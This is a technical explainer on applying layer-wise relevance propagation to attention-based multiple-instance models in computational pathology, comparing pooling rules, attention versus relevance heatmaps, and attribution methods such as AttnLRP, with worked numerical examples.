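# Layer-wise relevance propagation in attention-based multiple-instance models

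## What are a multiple-instance model and layer-wise relevance propagation?

A multiple-instance model is a machine-learning model that makes one prediction for a set of items. The set is called a bag, each item is called an instance, and the training data label only the bags. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It works backwards from the output, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that produced it, until every input has a signed share. In a multiple-instance model, adding up the shares within each instance gives that instance a score, which is positive if the instance counted towards the explained output and negative if it counted against it.

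Multiple-instance models originated in drug design in the 1990s, and layer-wise relevance propagation in image recognition in the 2010s. They are used together mostly in computational pathology, the analysis of scanned tissue slides by computer. A model there may take in ten thousand image patches and return one diagnosis, and a pathologist will want to know which patches the diagnosis was based on.

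### Bags and instances

Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, explain the problem with a locksmith who has to work out what shape of key opens a supply room. Each member of staff hands over a key chain with one key that opens the door, but nobody will say which key it is, and the locksmith may not try the lock. Their real interest was in drug molecules, which work by binding to a pocket on a larger molecule. A drug molecule can rotate its internal bonds and so take many shapes, of which one or a few fit the pocket, but the laboratory measures only whether the molecule as a whole is active. The molecule is the bag and its shapes are the instances, each a list of 166 numbers (162 distances from a central point to the molecule's surface, and four for the position of one oxygen atom).

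Dietterich and colleagues assumed that a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive. If t_k is the hidden label of instance k, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, then the label T of the bag is

T = max_k t_k

A negative label means that every instance in the bag is negative, whereas a positive label means that at least one instance is positive but doesn't identify which. Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) stated the same rule using the word "bag", which is still used, and applied it to picking stocks as well as to drugs.

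Pathology has the same problem on a larger scale. A digitised slide can have billions of pixels, too many for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into small patches. Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) write in *xMIL* that a bag typically has more than 1,000 patches and frequently more than 10,000; *GCE-MIL* (2026) gives a range from hundreds to tens of thousands. The label, such as a diagnosis or a survival time, applies to the whole slide. Labels for single patches are scarce because a pathologist would have to draw them by hand, which is impossible for some targets. For example, models can predict certain biomarkers (measurable traits of a disease, such as a mutation) from slides in which pathologists know of no visible pattern to mark.

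The 1997 assumption suits tumour detection, where one patch of tumour makes the slide positive, but it suits many other tasks badly. Hense and colleagues point out that a mutation may alter the tumour, the tissue around it and the healthy tissue, so a model may need to consider all of these together. A patch can also be ambiguous on its own, because a benign high-grade adenoma and a malignant adenocarcinoma may look alike at that scale. Hense and colleagues therefore drop hidden instance labels and instead ask how much each instance affects the bag's label.

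### Encoder, aggregation and head

Patches come in no meaningful order, so shuffling a bag must not change the prediction. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) starts from a theorem that any function unaffected by order can be written as g(Σ f(x)), where f transforms each item and g transforms the sum of the results. Multiple-instance networks typically have this form, with an encoder as f, an aggregation step in place of the sum and a head as g.

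The encoder turns patch k into an embedding h_k, a list of numbers that summarises the patch. In pathology, the encoder is often a large pretrained image network with frozen weights, followed by a small trainable layer. In that case, h_k is the output of the trainable layer and the input to the aggregation.

Older aggregation steps took the mean or the maximum of the embeddings, feature by feature, and had nothing to learn. Ilse and colleagues put in their place a weighted average whose weights come from a small network of their own. The model is known as AttnMIL:

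z = Σ_k a_k h_k

a_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

s_k = q · tanh(V h_k)

The matrix V and the vector q are learned, and tanh squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The middle line is the softmax, which turns arbitrary scores s_k into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, three instances with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the weights sum to 1, the pooled embedding z does not grow with bag size.

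Between −1 and 1 the tanh curve is nearly a straight line, and Ilse and colleagues suspected that this would limit what the attention network could learn. Their gated version adds a second learned matrix U:

s_k = q · (tanh(V h_k) ⊙ sigm(U h_k))

The sigmoid function, sigm, maps numbers to values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so each sigmoid value sets what fraction of the corresponding tanh entry is kept.

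Last comes the head. In its plainest form it is linear,

y = w · z + b

with a weight vector w and a bias b for the class in question. A model with several classes has a w and a b for each, and a sigmoid or softmax afterwards turns the outputs into probabilities. The design is still in service: *Do Foundation Models See Biology?* (2026), a study of the brain cancer glioblastoma, uses gated attention over embeddings of 256 numbers and a linear head with a bias. The other common design, TransMIL, lets the patches exchange information through a two-layer Transformer, and its head reads the result from one extra summary vector.

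### Dividing an output among its inputs

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines LRP by a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy. A neuron's relevance is the part of the explained output that LRP assigns to it. The output neuron's relevance is its own value. LRP then distributes each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it, and a lower neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives from above. The main constraint is that total relevance is conserved from layer to layer, so the relevances of the inputs add up to the output.

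In formulas, with R for relevance, i for a neuron in the lower layer and j for one in the layer above,

R_i = Σ_j (c_ij / Σ_m c_mj) · R_j

The quantity c_ij measures how much neuron i contributed to neuron j, and m runs over everything that feeds neuron j. A propagation rule is a choice of c_ij.

Conservation is not enough to make a division of relevance sensible. Consider a neuron with inputs x_1 = 2 and x_2 = 1, weights 3 and −2, and bias 1. Its output is 6 − 2 + 1 = 5, which is also the relevance to be divided between the inputs. Dividing it in proportion to the absolute sizes of their contributions, 6 to 2, gives them 3.75 and 1.25. These sum to 5, but the second input receives positive relevance even though it lowered the output by 2. Bach and colleagues use the same kind of rule as their own counterexample, because it gives every input relevance with the same sign as the prediction,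 regardless of whether the input raised or lowered the output.

Their basic rule, now called LRP-0, keeps the signs. Write p_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j for the sum that neuron j computes before its activation function. Then

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / p_j) · R_j

In the example, the inputs receive 6 and −2, which add up to 4 because the bias takes the remaining 1. Bach and colleagues mention the option of spreading the bias's share evenly over the inputs, which would give 6.5 and −1.5. Relevance can also change sign between layers. If a neuron has negative relevance, an input that reduced its activation correctly receives positive relevance, because it weakened evidence against the class.

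LRP-0 runs into difficulty when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The denominator p_j is then close to zero and the shares can become enormous. LRP-epsilon adds a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

R_i = Σ_j x_i w_ij / (p_j + ε · sign(p_j)) · R_j

The cost is some lost relevance, since the stabiliser absorbs a part just as the bias does. LRP-gamma, which Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, credit to Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, favours positive contributions. It replaces every weight w_ij by w_ij + γ · max(0, w_ij), above and below the fraction line, and treats the bias as one more weight on an input fixed at 1:

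R_i = Σ_j x_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / Σ_m x_m (w_mj + γ w_mj⁺) · R_j

The plus sign means the positive part, and m now includes the bias. For the neuron above, with ε and γ both set to 1 to make the differences visible (in practice, ε is far smaller), the rules divide the relevance of 5 as follows.

| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6.00 | −2.00 | 4.00 |
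| LRP-epsilon, ε = 1 | 5.00 | −1.67 | 3.33 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | 5.00 | −0.83 | 4.17 |

As γ grows, the second input's share shrinks towards zero. The choice of rule therefore affects how much negative evidence reaches the network's input layer, which is important for interpreting negative scores.

Two conventions complete the method. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, start from the class score before the softmax and set the relevance of all other classes to zero, so each class gets its own explanation from a separate backward pass. They also sum the relevance of all the numbers in a word's embedding to score the word. Likewise, the score r_k of instance k is the sum of the relevance of all its features. The calculation takes roughly the time of one backward pass, while methods that remove instances one at a time need a forward pass for each, or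 ten thousand passes for a large slide.

### LRP-0 as gradient times input

LRP-0 is simpler to describe in networks whose only nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In these networks, the relevance of an input is its value times the derivative of the output with respect to that input. The neuron above has inputs 2 and 1 and derivatives 3 and −2, so the relevances are again 6 and −2.

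The proof goes down the network one layer at a time. Suppose the claim already holds for the neurons of an upper layer, so that R_j = x_j · ∂y/∂x_j. If neuron j is active, the ReLU has left its sum alone, x_j equals p_j, and R_j / p_j is simply ∂y/∂x_j. Putting this into LRP-0 gives

R_i = x_i · Σ_j w_ij · ∂y/∂x_j = x_i · ∂y/∂x_i

where the sum runs over the active neurons and the last step is the chain rule. An inactive neuron has no relevance to hand down and a slope of zero, so it drops out of both calculations. At the top, the relevance is y and the derivative of y with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds there, and therefore in every layer below.

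In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) credit two groups with proving the equivalence for ReLUs in 2016 and show how it can fail for other activation functions. At a nonlinearity f with input p, LRP multiplies by the ratio f(p)/p, whereas the gradient multiplies by the slope of f at p. For a ReLU, both are 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. For a sigmoid they differ, since sigm(0) is 0.5 and the ratio grows without limit as p approaches zero. In their experiments, LRP-epsilon failed to produce meaningful attributions with sigmoid activations. Gated attention contains a sigmoid, a tanh and a softmax, so in AttnMIL the equivalence depends on how the backward pass handles the attention weights. Hense and colleagues treat them as constants.

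The link to the gradient makes LRP easier to compute. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that software can compute LRP by modifying a network's nonlinear layers and then running ordinary gradient times input, with no fractions and hence no ε. But gradients in deep networks are noisy, which makes LRP-0 noisy too, so Samek and colleagues would reserve it for simple functions such as the topmost layers. They recommend LRP-epsilon for fully connected layers near the output and list LRP-gamma for convolutional layers, which process an image region by region.

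### What an attention weight leaves out

Innani, You and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that AttnMIL computes an attention weight a_k for every instance in the forward pass, as part of the prediction, while a method like LRP has to run afterwards. Most studies that try to explain these models have simply coloured the slide by attention. Ilse and colleagues cautiously encouraged this, writing that high weights should ideally fall on the positive instances of a positive bag and that the weights can serve as a "proxy" for instance scores.

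The AttnMIL equations show why attention is a loose proxy for an instance's effect on the prediction. Each weight a_k is computed with an exponential, so it is never negative and cannot show that an instance counted against the prediction. The weights also sum to 1 in every bag, even when no patch is relevant to the question. The head's weight vector w does not appear in the formula for a_k, so reversing the sign of every entry in w reverses the sign of w · z but leaves the attention weights unchanged. *Do Foundation Models See Biology?* includes a model with nine prediction targets, a separate head for each and one shared set of attention weights, so its attention heatmap is the same for all nine targets.

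Training does tie the two together, since the attention network and the head learn from the same errors. But training rewards only correct classification, as *GCE-MIL* objects, and a patch can help with classification by counting against a class. *ReaMIL* (2026) adds that nothing guarantees that the high-attention patches would suffice for the prediction, or that the rest are uninformative. The problem is not limited to slides or to AttnMIL. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which deals with breast MRI, treats attention maps as not specific to any output class, even when they combine attention from several layers.

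This may be acceptable for a tumour detector, since the patches that matter are mostly evidence for a tumour. It is a bigger problem for survival prediction. In an example from Hense and colleagues, a strong immune response may indicate longer survival and an aggressive tumour pattern shorter survival. One slide can contain both, and an attention heatmap can show them in the same colour.

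## How does relevance pass through a pooling layer to the instances?

LRP goes back through the head before it reaches the pooling layer. With a linear head, LRP-0 gives feature d of the pooled embedding z the relevance R(z_d) = w_d z_d, which is that feature's term in the sum w · z. LRP then has to divide each R(z_d) among the d-th features of all the instances.

How relevance is divided among the instances depends on how the layer combined their embeddings in the forward pass, so it helps to compare several kinds of pooling on the same small bag. The bag has three instances with two features each, and the head has the weight vector w = (1, −1) and no bias.

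| Instance | Embedding h_k | Instance logit l_k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | +2 |
| 2 | (1, 4) | −3 |
| 3 | (2, 1.5) | +0.5 |

### Mean pooling

For a bag of K instances, mean pooling computes z = (1/K) Σ_k h_k. This is a linear layer in which every instance has the weight 1/K, so LRP-0 applies as it stands:

R(h_kd) = (h_kd / Σ_i h_id) · R(z_d)

The factor 1/K has cancelled from the fraction. Since Σ_i h_id equals K z_d, putting in R(z_d) = w_d z_d leaves w_d h_kd / K, and summing over the features gives

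r_k = l_k / K

Even with equal weights, the instances have different scores because their logits differ. Here the scores are 0.67, −1.00 and 0.17, which add up to an output of −0.17, so this model's output would count against the class.

Mean pooling can miss small findings in large bags. Suppose ten of 10,000 patches show tumour, each with a logit of +5. Together they add 0.005 to the output, and a logit of −0.01 in each of the other 9,990 patches would outweigh them. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022) report results consistent with this in *DTFD-MIL*. They averaged instance predictions on CAMELYON-16, a set of lymph-node slides where tumour usually fills a small part of the tissue, and got an AUC of 0.528. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive slide above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) On lung cancer slides, where tumours are much larger, the same method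 reached 0.901.

### Max pooling

A model with max pooling can either apply the head to every instance and keep the largest output, or keep the largest value of each embedding feature and then apply the head. *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) calls the first prediction-aggregation and the second embedding-aggregation. The order doesn't matter for mean pooling with a linear head, but it does for max pooling.

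Max pooling takes the largest instance output, y = max_k l_k, which is the 1997 rule for bag labels with logits in place of labels. LRP assigns the whole output to the instance with the largest logit, so the scores in the example are 2, 0 and 0. The second instance scores 0 despite its logit of −3, which is correct for this model because that logit could take any value below 2 without changing the output. A drawback is that two nearly identical tumour patches with logits of 2.00 and 1.99 would get scores of 2 and 0, and a heatmap would show one of them as irrelevant.

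With the maximum over features, z_d = max_k h_kd, and different instances can win different features. Arras and colleagues met this case in their text classifier, which keeps the largest value of each feature over all positions in a document. Their rule is

R(h_kd) = R(z_d) if instance k has the largest value of feature d, and 0 otherwise

They point out that gradients follow the same path during training. In the example, the first instance has the largest value for the first feature and the second instance has the largest for the second, so z = (3, 4) and y = −1. The instance scores are +3, −4 and 0. The first instance's score is higher than its own logit of 2 because the score leaves out its second feature, which contributed −1 to the logit but was smaller than the second instance's value. An instance's score therefore covers only the features for which it has the largest value. Barring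 ties, a model with 256 features can give a non-zero score to at most 256 patches, even if the slide contains many thousands.

So the same three embeddings and the same head give an output of +2 with one maximum and −1 with the other. Ilse and colleagues thought the maximum could be a good choice for instance outputs but might be inappropriate for embeddings. They also warned that training on a maximum over instance labels leads to vanishing gradients.

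### Log-sum-exp pooling

Between the mean and the maximum lies a smooth function that *SparseConvMIL* (2021) lists among the standard pooling operators and credits to Ramon and De Raedt (2000). Applied to instance logits, it reads

y = (1/M) log Σ_k exp(M l_k)

where a larger M brings the result closer to the maximum. A model can also apply it to each embedding feature.

This function isn't a weighted sum, so LRP has no ready-made contributions to work with. One way to get them is to differentiate. The slope of y with respect to l_k is

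p_k = exp(M l_k) / Σ_j exp(M l_j)

which is a softmax of the instance logits, and gradient times input gives r_k = p_k l_k. For the example with M = 1, the slopes are 0.813, 0.005 and 0.181, and the scores are 1.63, −0.02 and 0.09. At M = 5 the first slope is already above 0.999, which is winner-take-all for practical purposes. As M approaches zero, all the slopes approach 1/K and the scores become those of mean pooling.

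The scores add up to 1.70, however, while the output is 2.21. To see where the rest went, take the logarithm of p_k, which is M l_k − M y, multiply it by p_k and sum over the instances. Rearranged, this gives

y = Σ_k p_k l_k + H / M, with H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

The missing part is H / M, where H is the entropy of the slopes, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Dividing y in proportion to p_k l_k would restore conservation here, but it would inflate every score by 30 per cent. It would fail, for example, for a bag of 10,000 instances with logits of exactly zero. When M = 1, the output is log 10,000, or about 9.2, but there is no evidence in any instance to scale up. Averaging inside the logarithm instead of summing fixes this case.

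Log-sum-exp also gives little weight to negative evidence. The logits determine the slopes, so an instance with a strongly negative logit gets a slope near zero whenever the bag contains a more positive instance.

### Attention pooling

In attention pooling, a separate network computes the weights, so an instance with a strongly negative logit can still have a large weight. *Additive MIL*, by Javed, Juyal and colleagues, describes a case where this would be expected. Some benign tissue looks like cancer, and a model that has learned to tell the two apart may attend strongly to a patch of such tissue because it is evidence against cancer.

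The rule that Hense and colleagues use in xMIL-LRP comes from earlier work on Transformers, where it goes by the name of AH-rule. It treats the attention weights as constants in the backward pass and is called the fixed-attention rule here. Once the weights are constants, attention pooling is a linear layer like the mean, only with unequal weights, and LRP-0 gives

R(h_kd) = [a_k h_kd / Σ_i a_i h_id] · R(z_d)

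The denominator is z_d, the pooled feature itself, so the shares within a feature add up to R(z_d).

With a linear head, the rule reduces to something much shorter. LRP-0 in the head has set R(z_d) = w_d z_d, so

R(h_kd) = (a_k h_kd / z_d) · w_d z_d = a_k w_d h_kd

and the sum over the features is

r_k = a_k Σ_d w_d h_kd = a_k l_k

Each instance's score is its attention weight times its logit. The attention weight is never negative, so the score has the same sign as the logit. The scores over the bag add up to w · z, which is the output without the head's bias.

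Now let the attention weights in the example be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The pooled embedding is z = (2.3, 1.95) and the output is 2.3 − 1.95 = 0.35.

| Instance | Attention a_k | Logit l_k | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | Score r_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | +2 | +1.80 | −0.60 | +1.20 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −3 | +0.30 | −1.20 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 0.1 | +0.5 | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | +2.30 | −1.95 | +0.35 |

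An attention heatmap would show the second instance as the second most important, in a weaker shade of the same colour as the first. The relevance scores show that it nearly cancelled the first, which is why the output is only 0.35 even though the most attended instance has a logit of 2. The attention weights alone cannot explain this. The logits alone would also be misleading, because the largest in magnitude is −3 but the output is positive.

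The identity r_k = a_k l_k depends on the rule used in the head. LRP-epsilon, which Hense and colleagues use for linear layers, multiplies every score in the bag by the same factor, y / (y + ε · sign(y)), so it preserves the scores' signs and ranking. LRP-gamma changes their relative sizes. With γ = 1, the head divides relevance using weights of (2, −1), which gives scores of 0.40, −0.08 and 0.03. These still add up to 0.35, but the second score's magnitude falls from three quarters of the first's to one fifth.

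The short formula is nearly correct for most AttnMIL classifiers because the head is often just a linear layer, according to Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026). *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* gives an example from a regression model for breast cancer slides, which predicts a score for homologous recombination deficiency, a defect in DNA repair, as the difference from a clinical cutoff of 42. On the slide shown, attention and LRP highlighted broadly similar structures, but LRP also split the remaining tissue into a smaller area that lowered the prediction and a larger one that had no effect on it. In the formula, tissue can have a relevance score near zero because either its attention weight or its logit is close to zero, whereas tissue in the smaller area must have a negative logit and enough attention for that logit to affect the prediction. This single slide was picked as an illustration,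 so it shows what the sign adds to a heatmap but not how often the sign matters.

### Other routes to attention times logit

Nobody needs LRP to arrive at a_k l_k. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification*, got there by writing out the forward pass. They substituted the weighted average into the linear head and read off the terms:

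y = b + Σ_k a_k (w · h_k)

Each instance's contribution to the output is visible in the sum, but AttriMIL uses a slightly different quantity, called the attribute score. It leaves out the division in the softmax and multiplies the logit by exp(s_k), where s_k is the raw attention score. This changes only the scale within one bag, but it affects comparisons between bags because the softmax weight a_k depends on how many other instances share the attention.

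Suppose the unnormalised weights in the example are 6, 3 and 1. Duplicating every patch on the slide leaves the output at 0.35 but halves each attention weight and LRP score. The first instance's LRP score drops from 1.20 to 0.60, while its attribute score stays at 12. Attribute scores are therefore better for comparing patches across slides, but worse for accounting for a prediction because they don't add up to the output.

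Cai and colleagues wanted comparable scores because they use them in training. One penalty discourages large jumps in score between neighbouring patches, because tumour cells cluster. Another pushes the highest attribute score in a positive slide above zero and above the highest score in a negative slide, which it pushes below zero. Ordinary AttnMIL training has no such term, so it doesn't directly require a benign patch to have a negative logit.

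Earlier researchers had thought it infeasible to recover class probabilities for single instances from an attention model. Zhang and colleagues noticed that AttnMIL has the same form as an image classifier that averages its feature maps over all locations, with instances in place of locations. They could therefore use Grad-CAM, a method for showing which parts of an image support a class. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class output and sums the weighted maps.

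To make the attention-weighted sum look like a plain average, they rescale each embedding to ĥ_k = K a_k h_k. The mean of the rescaled embeddings is then z. With a linear head, the gradient of the output with respect to feature d of any ĥ_k is w_d / K, and so is the average of these gradients over the bag. Grad-CAM's signal for instance k is therefore

L_k = Σ_d (w_d / K) · K a_k h_kd = a_k l_k

which is the LRP score again. The last step in DTFD-MIL is new. Each class has its own signal, and a softmax over the classes turns the signals of one instance into probabilities. If the example has a second class with the opposite weight vector, the three instances have probabilities of 0.92, 0.14 and 0.52 for the first class.

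These probabilities are easy to misread on a large slide. With 10,000 patches and equal attention, a patch with a logit of +5 has a signal of 0.0005 and a probability of 0.50025. A value near 0.5 therefore reflects the patch's small weight in the prediction more than whether it contains tumour. Zhang and colleagues left patches near 0.5 out of their heatmaps as uninformative.

Zhang and colleagues compared their probabilities with attention on parts of five CAMELYON-16 slides. The probabilities traced the tumours more accurately and, on tumour-free slides, removed most of the false alarms that attention produced. The comparison is a little unfair to attention, though, because the team rescaled each slide's attention weights to run from 0 to 1 before plotting. Even a tumour-free slide therefore had a patch at full brightness.

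DTFD-MIL itself uses the probabilities to select patches. It splits each slide into smaller bags, picks instances from each, and trains a second model on them. Picking only the instance with the highest tumour probability gave an AUC of 0.907 on CAMELYON-16. Adding the instance with the lowest probability raised this to 0.941, and the same change raised the AUC on the lung slides from 0.919 to 0.961. Low-probability patches evidently hold information that a classifier can use. Picking by highest attention did about as well (0.945 and 0.955), so the experiment doesn't show that the derived probabilities select better patches than attention does.

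### Non-linear heads and Additive MIL

Some heads have a hidden layer, and then there is no single weight vector w with which to compute an instance logit. The fixed-attention rule still has a simple form. Whatever rules LRP uses in the head, it arrives at the pooling layer with one number R(z_d) for each feature. If g_d stands for R(z_d) / z_d, the rule gives

r_k = a_k Σ_d g_d h_kd = a_k (g · h_k)

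The vector g replaces w, but it varies from bag to bag. In a ReLU head with LRP-0, g is the gradient of the output at z, because LRP-0 is equivalent to gradient times input in such a head. Different bags activate different hidden neurons, so the same patch with the same attention weight can have a positive score on one slide and a negative score on another. Grad-CAM gives the same expression because it also multiplies by the gradient at z. Cai and colleagues' approach doesn't extend to a head with a hidden layer, because the output no longer splits into a separate term for each instance.

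In survival models, the last steps are non-linear even though the layer above the pooling is linear. The model of Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues has one output for each time interval, passes each through a sigmoid and combines the results into a risk score. They use gradient times input from the risk score back to the outputs before the sigmoids, and ordinary LRP from there on. For AttnMIL with LRP-0, this again gives r_k = a_k (g · h_k), where g is the sum of the intervals' weight vectors, each multiplied by the slope of the risk score with respect to that interval's output.

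In 2022 Javed and colleagues proposed changing the model instead of the explanation. Write ψ for the head, which may have hidden layers. A standard attention model computes

y = ψ(Σ_k a_k h_k)

and Additive MIL moves the head inside the sum:

y = Σ_k ψ(a_k h_k)

Each instance now has its own output ψ(a_k h_k) for each class, and the bag's output is exactly their sum, so no propagation is needed to find each instance's contribution. If ψ is linear and has no bias, the two formulas are identical and the contribution is a_k l_k, so Additive MIL only makes a difference when the head is non-linear. Javed and colleagues also applied the change to other pooling methods, building additive versions of mean pooling and TransMIL.

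They also prove that the contributions are proportional to Shapley values, which come from game theory and average an instance's effect over all the smaller bags it could join. This holds for a sum of separate terms because adding an instance always adds the same amount. Like the fixed-attention rule, the result assumes that the attention weights do not change when the bag does. A softmax violates this assumption because it raises the remaining weights whenever an instance is removed.

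In Additive MIL, instances cannot interact inside the head. With a single-ReLU head, ψ(z) = max(0, w · z), and the bag from before, the standard model still outputs 0.35. The additive model applies the ReLU to 1.20, −0.90 and 0.05 separately, gets 1.20, 0 and 0.05, and returns their sum, 1.25. The second instance no longer affects the output, because the ReLU sets its negative contribution to zero before it can offset the first. A larger head could avoid this by learning to pass negative contributions through.

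Combinations of findings are harder to recover. Suppose two patches have weighted embeddings a_k h_k of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the head is max(0, z_1 + z_2 − 1). The head outputs 1 for both patches together but 0 for either alone. No additive head can do this, since two contributions of 0 add up to 0. An additive head can approximate it by giving each patch half of the evidence and letting the final sigmoid respond steeply to the total, which may be enough for many diagnoses. This fails when one finding changes the meaning of another, unless an earlier layer has already mixed the two patches' embeddings, as TransMIL's does.

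Javed and colleagues acknowledge the loss of expressive power but found no practical example of it in their data, which covered tumour detection and cancer subtypes. Hense and colleagues expect it to hurt performance in tasks such as predicting mutations, where the evidence may be spread over several kinds of tissue. Additive scores also require training an additive model, whereas LRP can explain a model with a non-linear head that is already in use.

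## Should the attention weights themselves receive relevance?

The formula r_k = a_k l_k depends on treating the attention weights as constants in the backward pass. But a small network computes each a_k from the embeddings, so a change to h_k changes both factors of the product a_k h_k. Standard LRP has no rule for a product of two input-dependent quantities, because its rules divide relevance among the terms of a sum with fixed weights.

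One workaround is to treat one factor as a fixed weight. If a_k is fixed, the embedding of instance k receives a_k l_k and the attention weight receives nothing. If the embedding is fixed, the attention weight receives a_k l_k instead. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove in *AttnLRP* that doing both doubles the total relevance. A method therefore needs a rule for how much relevance each factor receives.

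### What gradient times input adds

Plain gradient times input avoids the decision by differentiating through everything. Take AttnMIL with a linear head and b = 0, so that y = Σ_k a_k l_k. Changing h_k affects the output through the logit l_k and also through the attention score s_k, which goes into the softmax. Raising s_k by a small amount raises a_k in proportion to a_k (1 − a_k) and lowers every other weight a_j in proportion to a_j a_k. The effect on the output is

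∂y/∂s_k = a_k l_k − a_k Σ_j a_j l_j = a_k (l_k − y)

Now write g_k for h_k · ∇s_k, the embedding times the gradient of its own attention score. The chain rule gives

r_k = h_k · ∂y/∂h_k = a_k l_k + a_k (l_k − y) g_k

The first term is the fixed-attention score. The second depends on whether the instance's logit lies above or below the bag's output. Since y is the attention-weighted mean of the logits, the deviations l_k − y average to zero under the attention weights, and the second terms add up to a covariance:

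Σ_k r_k = y + Cov_a(l, g)

Conservation therefore fails unless l_k and g_k are uncorrelated under the attention weights. They rarely will be, because both come from the same embeddings.

The three-instance bag from the last section shows how large the effect can be. Its attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 could come from a linear attention network, s_k = u · h_k, with u ≈ (2.51, 1.45). In a linear network, g_k equals s_k.

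| Instance | a_k l_k | g_k | Added term | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.20 | 8.99 | +8.90 | +10.10 |
| 2 | −0.90 | 8.30 | −8.34 | −9.24 |
| 3 | +0.05 | 7.20 | +0.11 | +0.16 |
| Sum | +0.35 | | +0.67 | +1.02 |

The relevance scores add up to almost three times the output, and the first two are about ten times their fixed-attention values. The attention weights depend only on the differences between the attention scores s_k, which are less than 2 here, but the added term is proportional to g_k itself. A real AttnMIL network applies a tanh between the instance features and s_k. Where the tanh saturates, g_k is close to zero and gradient times input is close to a_k l_k, so the size of the discrepancy will vary between models.

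*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proved the corresponding equation for self-attention, the kind of attention in a Transformer. In self-attention, the network computes three vectors from each item's embedding: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one item's query with another's key is the attention score between them, and the output at each position is an attention-weighted sum of values. The paper simplifies its equation by assuming that scores and embeddings average to zero. The covariance counts twice in this equation because the input affects the attention scores through both queries and keys. In AttnMIL it counts once, since the vector q acts as a single learned query that is the same for every slide.

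### Treating the weights as constants

Ali and colleagues regard attention weights as gates that set how much of each embedding passes through. Holding these weights constant restores conservation of relevance. Without conservation, they warn, an explanation may over- or under-represent some attention heads (the parallel attention computations within a layer). The rule is also easy to program, because it only requires treating the weights as constants during differentiation.

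The idea is older than its use in Transformers. LSTMs read a sequence one item at a time and multiply signals by gates with values between 0 and 1. In 2017 and 2019, Leila Arras and others extended LRP to these networks with a rule that gives all relevance to the signal and none to the gate. In their 2025 paper, Arras and colleagues call this rule "signal-take-all" and point out that treating attention as fixed applies the same rule. The analogy is imperfect because an LSTM gate can open without closing another, whereas attention weights must sum to 1, so every instance's score affects every other instance's weight.

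### Dividing relevance between weight and embedding

Achtibat and colleagues object that holding attention weights fixed gives queries and keys no relevance, which makes the explanation less faithful and rules out studying those parts of the network. Their method, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors. One argument for the equal split is that both factors have the same Shapley value, since setting either to zero makes the product zero.

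Zero is a natural baseline for an embedding, but less so for an attention weight. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, and if the attention network had no preference among K instances, each weight would be 1/K. Achtibat and colleagues do take this default into account in the next step, where relevance goes back through the softmax:

R(s_k) = s_k · (R(a_k) − a_k Σ_j R(a_j))

The softmax rule proposed by Achtibat and colleagues is gradient times input for the softmax layer alone, and it doesn't conserve relevance. They defend this by comparing the lost relevance to that of a bias, since a softmax whose K inputs are all zero still outputs 1/K for each, which can't be attributed to any input.

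Earlier versions of LRP for Transformers forced the softmax to conserve relevance. This can assign relevance to an attention score of zero, and the next layer down then divides by that zero. When Achtibat and colleagues tried two such rules on the language model LLaMa 2, they got relevances with magnitudes of up to 10^15, compared with at most 4 for both AttnLRP and fixed attention.

Working AttnLRP through AttnMIL with a linear head gives a familiar formula. The attention weight and the embedding each receive ½ a_k l_k. The softmax rule turns the weight's half into ½ a_k (l_k − y) s_k, and if the attention network has no biases, all of that reaches h_k. Altogether,

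r_k = ½ a_k l_k + ½ a_k (l_k − y) s_k

This is half of gradient times input, with s_k in place of g_k. For the linear attention network above, s_k equals g_k, so the AttnLRP scores are 5.05, −4.62 and 0.08, half of those in the last column. They sum to 0.51 instead of 0.35. With a tanh in the network the methods differ, because AttnLRP passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, and the added term doesn't shrink when the tanh flattens out. So in this model AttnLRP brings back the covariance that the fixed-attention rule was meant to remove.

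### Weighting attention by its gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed two methods in 2021 that keep the attention map but make it specific to a class. Achtibat and colleagues describe the first as weighting attention by a combination of gradients and LRP-like relevances. The second omits the relevances and multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. It sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. At each layer, it then adds an identity matrix to represent the residual connection, which carries embeddings past the attention step unchanged, and it multiplies the resulting matrices across layers.

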